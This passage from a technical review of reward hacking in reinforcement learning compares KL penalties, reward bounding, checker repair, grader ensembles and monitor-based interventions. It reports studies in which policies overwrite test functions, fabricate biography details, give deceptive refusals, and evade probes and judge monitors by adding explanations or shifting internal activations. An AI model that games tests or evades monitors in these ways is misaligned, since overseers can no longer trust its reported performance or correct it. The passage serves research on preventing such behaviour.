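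| GRPO, no penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 0.95 | 6.73 |
| GRPO, no penalty or division by standard deviation | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty on every image, β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| *GARDO* without the diversity bonus | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| *GARDO* | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

Using a selective penalty, He and colleagues matched the proxy scores of unpenalised training with much less damage to image quality. The ordinary KL penalty protected quality better on both tasks, but the model learned less in the same number of steps. The selective method also relies on a diversity bonus, without which quality on the object task fell to 8.61, well below its starting value.

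A test based on disagreement between reward models works only if the other models make different mistakes from the proxy. In the experiments with reasoning judges, a policy's deceptive refusals fooled its training judge as well as gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so comparing those graders would probably have missed them.

### Clipping does not stop exploitation

The runs without a KL penalty in *GARDO* show that clipping does little to prevent exploitation. These runs still used GRPO's clipping, but proxy scores rose while image quality fell below its starting level. This is to be expected, because the clipping limit resets with each batch, so small changes can add up over training.

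In Huang, Jiang and colleagues' theory, clipping can't replace the KL penalty either. The penalty determines each stage's target policy, while clipping limits the noise from reusing samples after the policy has changed. They recommend a clipping range that leaves the target policy unclipped, so clipping puts no extra limit on the exploits that policy contains.

The available results for reasoning models concern learning. NVIDIA got its best validation scores after raising the upper clipping limit to 1.4, because this kept the policy's output more varied. Ackermann and colleagues' unregularised policy collapsed on GSM8K, but that result doesn't test clipping. They made only one update per batch, so the current policy was always the one that had generated the samples, and clipping never took effect.

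### Early stopping needs a trustworthy signal

Early stopping limits exploitation if the policy improves first and starts exploiting the reward later. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty affected the gold score in much the same way as stopping sooner. In AlpacaFarm, however, adding a KL penalty raised the win rate by 4 to 9 points even though every run stopped early. One reason may be that the researchers could choose the best of several penalty strengths, whereas the run without a penalty had no equivalent setting to tune.

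Knowing when to stop training is harder, because the proxy reward keeps rising during exploitation. Miao and colleagues propose a signal based on their latent space. If the initial policy's representations are roughly normally distributed, about 1% of its responses should lie beyond a known distance from the mean. They track the share of responses beyond that distance during training. With an ordinary reward model, this share stayed low at first and then rose sharply, at which point a developer could stop training.

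Any such signal fails if exploitation never shows up in it. The policies that learned deceptive refusals kept improving on their second grader until the end, so a rule to stop when that grader's score fell would never have stopped them. In Zhang's Python experiments, the share of rewarded programs that failed extra tests stayed about the same throughout, so it had no turning point to use as a stopping signal.

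### What each method assumes about the errors

Each of these methods works without a list of the reward's errors, but only if the errors have a certain form or the developer knows something else about them.

| Method | What has to be true or available | Evidence on reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed KL penalty | Exploits are rare under the initial policy | Tested against an unreliable judge and in coding environments |
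| Reference resets | The reward is more accurate where each stage settles | Used in long runs, without a measure of exploitation |
| Gradient regularisation | Errors form sharp peaks | Tested against an unreliable judge and with format rewards |
| IBL | Exploits look unusual to a learned reward model | None; tested on chat and summaries |
| *GARDO* | Other graders disagree about exploits | None; tested on images |
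| Clipping | Nothing | Used widely, without a test of whether it limits exploitation |
| Early stopping | A reliable sign that exploitation has begun | Some gold scores peak and then fall, but others give no warning |

Chi-squared and Rényi penalties share the KL penalty's assumption, but they charge more for making rare responses common.

The assumptions matter most when unit tests supply the reward. A test suite has no latent space, so IBL doesn't apply. An exploit that works on every problem may be flat, and it may no longer be rare if earlier training included a few examples of cheating. The method in *GARDO* could still work if the developer had a second, stricter set of tests to check for disagreement with the first, but the developer could also put those stricter tests directly into the reward.

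## Repairing the reward and watching the training run

A KL penalty does not correct errors in the reward. Developers can change the reward itself by limiting extreme scores, correcting the checker, retraining the reward model or combining several graders. They can also use a monitor to flag exploits during training. None of these measures limits how far the policy moves from the initial policy, so developers can use them with or without a KL penalty.

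### Limiting extreme scores

Clipping replaces every score above a ceiling with the ceiling. Without clipping, the policy in the t⁻³ example could raise its average score by 15 at a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. With a ceiling of 100, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain at that divergence to about 1.2. A fixed ceiling therefore removes the failure that Kwa and colleagues describe for heavy-tailed errors.

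Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use a smoother limit. They take a response's score r, subtract the score r_ref of a response that the initial policy gave to the same prompt, and apply a sigmoid:

shaped reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

In the Bradley–Terry model, the shaped reward is the probability that the reward model assigns to people preferring the new response to the initial policy's. It is 0.5 when the two responses have the same score, 0.88 when the new response leads by 2 points, and 0.99995 when it leads by 10, so the last 8 points add only 0.12.

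Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO on general conversations, using a KL penalty with β = 0.005. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the trained policies' responses with the initial policy's. These are the win rates, adjusted for length:

| Change to the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Clip to within one standard deviation of the average | 0.0% |
| Subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation | 0.03% |
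| Take the logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Average the weights of five reward models (WARM) | 60.7% |
| Rescale between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the lead over the initial policy | 70.8% |

Clipping probably failed because its limits depended on the average and spread of the scores, which changed during training. As the policy found higher-scoring exploits, the upper limit rose too. In a separate test, lowering a fixed upper limit reduced exploitation. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect, lowering the proxy reward and raising the win rate.

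The two measures can also reinforce each other. When the reward cannot exceed 1 and β is 0.005, the KL penalty for moving more than 200 nats from the initial policy is larger than the maximum reward. Without a limit on the reward, a high enough score can outweigh the penalty at any distance.

### What a bounded reward still gets wrong

A sigmoid preserves the order of the scores, so an exploit that scored higher than an honest answer still does. Suppose the honest answer leads the initial policy's response by 3 points and the exploit leads by 8. The sigmoid shrinks the gap between them from 5 to 0.047. At the penalised optimum with β = 0.05, the exploit's odds against the honest answer rise by a factor of 2.6, rather than the e¹⁰⁰ it would be without the sigmoid. Without a KL penalty, even a gap of 0.047 favours the exploit.

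GRPO can undo much of the sigmoid's benefit, because dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies small differences in reward. Fu and colleagues found that the sigmoid helped less under GRPO than under PPO, but they attribute this instead to the second network that PPO trains to predict rewards. Extreme rewards make that network unstable, and GRPO doesn't have one. With GRPO and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% without the sigmoid and ended near 62% with it. For a Qwen3 model that showed no lasting exploitation, the sigmoid lowered the final win rate from 84% to 81%.

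Fu and colleagues did not test reasoning tasks. Exact matches and pass/fail tests already give scores between 0 and 1, so bounding them again changes nothing. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) that best-of-N selection can make the true reward rise and then fall even when proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Selection depends only on the order of the scores, so a transformation that preserves the order would not change which response is selected.

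Bounding the reward can also distort a goal whose true value is heavy-tailed. Suppose one program reliably runs ten times as fast as the baseline, while another runs a hundred times as fast on a fifth of inputs and no faster on the rest. The second has the higher average speed-up, 20.8 against 10. If the reward is capped at 10, the second program's average reward drops to 2.8 and training pushes toward the first. A program that falsifies its measured time still earns the maximum of 10. A cap doesn't cause this distortion when the reward is for correctness, because an answer is either right or wrong.

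### Which checker errors to repair first

Correcting a checker removes the reward for an exploit, but developers rarely have time to find every error. Li and colleagues show that judging a repair by how many wrong answers it stops the checker from accepting can be badly misleading.

In their multiplication task, they gave the checker two kinds of error. It accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, and on each problem it also accepted a second wrong answer specific to that problem. One repair removed the shared wrong answer and the other removed all the problem-specific ones, so each eliminated 64 mistaken acceptances. Both repairs started from the same trained model.

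At a learning rate of 0.001, true accuracy reached 98.7% after the first repair and 90.9% after the second, a gap of 8 points. At a learning rate of 0.003, the gap grew to 38 points (standard error 9). The checker's reward stayed at 0.973 or higher in every case, so a developer watching only that number would not have noticed the lower accuracy.

Most of the larger gap comes from shared parameters, which favour a wrong answer that works on every problem over one that works on a single problem. When Li and colleagues gave each problem separate parameters, the gap was only 6 points.

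The size of the effect depends heavily on the learning rate, and the model was tiny. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found a similar pattern in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models either answered short factual questions or said "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if the grader rejected it, while "I don't know" always earned 0.5.

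Correcting the grader's verdicts on a few questions can preserve most of a model's correct answers in that category. In one experiment by Yue and Vance, the 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama-3.1-8B already answered correctly. They copied a judge's verdicts on the training set and changed only the verdicts on those twelve. On questions it had not trained on, the trained model refused to name 5% of the former capitals it had known when the grader accepted all twelve answers, and 90% when the grader rejected them all.

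Random errors had a different effect. Another grader accepted a random 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers to training questions, but only about 35% on new questions. The model had memorised the grader's individual errors without learning anything general from them. Such errors can still waste training, but they do less damage on new questions than errors that follow a pattern.

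These runs used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.2, two hundred times R1-Zero's, but the models still learned a general rule from a few wrong verdicts.

Some judges of reasoning tasks make this kind of repeated error. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judges with access to the reference answer often accept responses containing only an opener such as "Solution", or even just a non-word symbol. The weakness appeared across datasets, prompt formats and model families, so one such response could earn reward on many problems.

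A developer auditing a checker should therefore group the wrong answers it accepts by type and try each type on many problems. The audit has to use answers the policy writes, since an error the policy never makes does no harm. This takes more work than counting errors, and it requires people or a stricter checker to identify the wrong answers.

Because a reward model has no explicit rules to correct, *IR³* (2026) proposes splitting the model's score into a part that reflects the intended qualities and a part that reflects exploited ones. Training can then either subtract the exploited part from the reward or use only the intended part, with a KL term that keeps the corrected policy close to the one before correction. Exploited features that the method fails to identify stay in the reward.

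### Retraining the reward model during the run

Developers can also label some of the policy's new responses and retrain the reward model on them, as Ziegler and colleagues did alongside their KL penalty.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold grader labelled pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model. Their KL penalty (β = 0.0001) was too weak to restrain the policy much.

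In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round it stayed positive even at large distances, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some exploitation remained after the fourth.

Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked best, while using only the latest labels helped less. Training on all the labels also takes the most resources, because every round needs new labels and the training set keeps growing.

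Restarting each round from the initial policy was the most reliable choice, because it discarded any exploits from the previous round. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, improving the reward model often did not fix a policy that had already learned to exploit the old version. But in a long reasoning run, restarting would also discard weeks of legitimate progress.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model on the old comparisons instead of collecting new labels, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is more likely to write. This improved results on summarisation and chat. The method requires the initial policy's probability of writing each labelled response.

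Reweighting old labels has limits, though. At a distance of 10 nats, the weights are so uneven that 100,000 labelled responses provide about as much information as five or fewer equally weighted ones. If the policy has learned to write something that never appeared in the old data, reweighting can't show how people would judge it.

For reasoning tasks, a rule-based checker can supply some of the labels for training the reward model. *Cooper* (2025) updates the reward model and the policy together, relying on the checker usually being right when it accepts an answer. The paper reports less exploitation and better training overall. Its reward model starts with an accuracy of 89.4% on VerifyBench, a test of answer checking. The method needs problems with stored answers, and any errors in the checker can enter the reward model.

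### Several graders can share one mistake

If graders make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. Suppose each of n graders has errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The error of the average then has a standard deviation of

√[ ρ + (1 − ρ)/n ]

Averaging the scores of five equally noisy graders with independent errors reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.45 times that of a single grader. If the graders' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the ratio is 0.77, and adding more graders cannot bring it below 0.71.

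*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the n reward models in an ensemble are unbiased, the trained policy's expected true reward approaches the best achievable value at a rate of 1/√n, so halving the shortfall takes about four times as many models. Flaws that the models share limit how much true reward the ensemble can recover.

Graders often share flaws. Yue and Vance found that four judges from different companies tended to reject the same correct answers. They then trained two models on a majority vote of five judges, set to accept only 35% of the untrained model's answers. The vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers about former capitals. The two models stopped answering questions about 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known.

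*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested a group of evaluators on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, but accuracy still rose and then collapsed while the group's reward kept increasing. The policy had found responses that fooled the evaluators as a group.

Ensembles can still help for a while. WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, raised the win rate in Fu and colleagues' experiment from 0.1% to 60.7%. When they trained for twice as long, WARM's win rate declined, but the sigmoid's did not. Averaging weights also takes less compute during RL than running several graders, since it produces a single model.

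Wolf and colleagues combined reward models from successive rounds and found little benefit over using the latest one alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, the combination did better and came close to the performance of a single model trained on all the data. The quality of the individual reward models seems to matter at least as much as their number.

### Penalising or removing suspicious responses

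A developer can also leave a faulty reward in place and try to catch exploits as they appear. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) study this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using LeetCode programming problems. They use GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to write code without a chain of thought. Code earns 0.5 points for compiling and another 3 for passing the tests.

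The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will check the solution. If the model's code defines its own function with that name, that function replaces the real tests. Unlike in several coding experiments described earlier, the model receives no explanation of the loophole and no prior training in using it.

The same researchers ran an earlier version in December 2025, with 200 training steps and three runs per method. Before training, the model tried to replace the tests in 0.09% of responses. After training with no intervention, it exploited the loophole in 79% of responses. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but also replaced the tests.

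They compared two ways of using a monitor. A penalty subtracts 3 points from the reward of a flagged response, while screening removes the response from the update. The monitors were exact labels, a probe (a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activity) and a judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They also tried inoculation prompting, which asks the model to exploit the tests during training and drops the request afterwards, in the hope that the model won't exploit them unasked.

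| Intervention | Exploitation after training | Task performance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact labels, penalty | About 0% | Better than training without the loophole |
| Exact labels, screening | 0.9% | Better than training without the loophole |
| Labels with 10% random errors, penalty | 15% on average; one run of three learned the exploit | Lower than with exact labels |
| Probe, penalty | 0% | Higher than with the judge |
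| Probe, screening | One run of three learned the exploit | Higher than with the judge |
| Judge, penalty | Reduced | Much lower than with exact labels |
| Judge, screening | Two runs of three learned the exploit | Much lower than with exact labels |
| Inoculation prompting | From low to almost complete | Lowest with the most protective prompt |

Training with exact labels can avoid the exploit without losing performance, but a developer who had those labels could correct the reward instead. With imperfect monitors, penalties prevented exploitation better than screening did, but screening kept task performance about 2 points higher at the same monitor accuracy.

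Screening can fail abruptly. In one run, the monitor removed more than half the responses, including many honest ones. The few exploits it missed then made up much of the remaining batch, and the policy learned from them quickly.

### Random errors and errors with a pattern

The probe's success did not carry over to a harder test. In the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues ran each method ten times, for up to 400 steps, and trained the main probe on data from other tasks. When they penalised responses flagged by this probe or by a Qwen3 235B judge, most runs still learned the exploit. Task performance ended slightly below its starting level with the probe and slightly above it with the judge.

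Yet simulated monitors that made random errors and were right only 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as these real monitors. A monitor with random errors can work because an exploit can still earn less on average than an honest attempt. An exploit earns 0.5 when caught and 3.5 when missed, so it averages 0.8 if the monitor catches 90% of exploits. An honest attempt with a 35% chance of success averages about 1.25, even after penalties for false alarms. By the same arithmetic, an honest attempt earns less than an exploit if its chance of success falls below 20%.

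A real monitor makes systematic errors that training can find. Under the judge, the policies learned to add an explanation after their exploiting code. These explanations appeared in 29% of exploits, compared with 5% without the judge. The policies also printed labelled test results more often. Both features made the judge less likely to flag an exploit. Against the probe, the policies first wrote the kinds of exploits it already missed. Later, their internal activity changed so that the probe gave the same text lower scores.

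A judge's accuracy before training did not predict how well it would resist exploitation. Four judges performed similarly on a fixed set of responses, but training against GLM 5.1, the most robust of them, led to a final task performance of 19.4%, compared with 12.7% for Qwen3 235B. Adding a second judge might not have helped much, because responses from the policies trained against Qwen3 235B lowered its accuracy by 43 points and that of three other judges by 30 to 34 points.

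A probe trained on exploits from this environment worked better. Wong and colleagues collected examples from three unmonitored runs, then repeated those runs with the probe in place, and none of the repeated runs learned the exploit. The probe also suppressed exploitation in seven new runs, but the policies' internal activity in those runs had begun to change in ways that helped evade the probe. This approach requires a developer to let some runs exploit the reward first, and it covers only the exploits that appear in those runs.

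### How much pressure to apply

With a weak monitor penalty, the exploit still increased the total reward, so the policy learned it without needing to evade the monitor. Strengthening the penalty made the monitor's score a large part of the reward. When Wong and colleagues doubled the penalty and scaled it with the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended up giving only incorrect answers, because the policy had learned to get good scores from the monitor instead of solving the problems.

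Screening with a probe prevented the changes in internal activity, because a removed response gives the policy no information about how to avoid the probe. The policies could still learn exploits that the probe had never detected. Screening with a judge brought no benefit.

Easier problems helped too, because the policy could earn more reward without the exploit. Without a monitor, all runs on the hardest problem set learned the exploit, compared with 60% on the easiest. Runs that learned it on easier problems took about 70 steps longer to do so. A developer who wants the policy to solve hard problems can train on easier ones for only part of the run.

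Wong and colleagues applied these lessons in two other environments. In one, the policy could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the other, it wrote short biographies and could raise its score by inventing details. They made the monitors flag more responses, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used either a stronger judge or screening with a probe. These are the changes in exploitation compared with unmonitored training:

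| Monitor | Medical advice | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Improved probe | −22.4 points | −9 points |
| Improved judge | −23.2 points | −86.2 points |

On medical advice, both monitors reduced exploitation to the level of training without the loophole, with little or no loss in performance. On biographies, the original judge had not reduced exploitation, so the choice of judge and threshold mattered a great deal. The probe did poorly there because it detected only about 30% of the exploits that emerged during training, compared with 68% on the data used to build it.

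Wong and colleagues used a KL penalty in all of these runs, but the unmonitored policies still exploited the reward. They did not compare penalty strengths, so the experiments don't show whether a stronger penalty would have made the monitors harder to evade. Their models wrote no chain of thought. A monitor that relied on one would face an extra difficulty, because UK AISI found that a KL penalty can make written reasoning less faithful.
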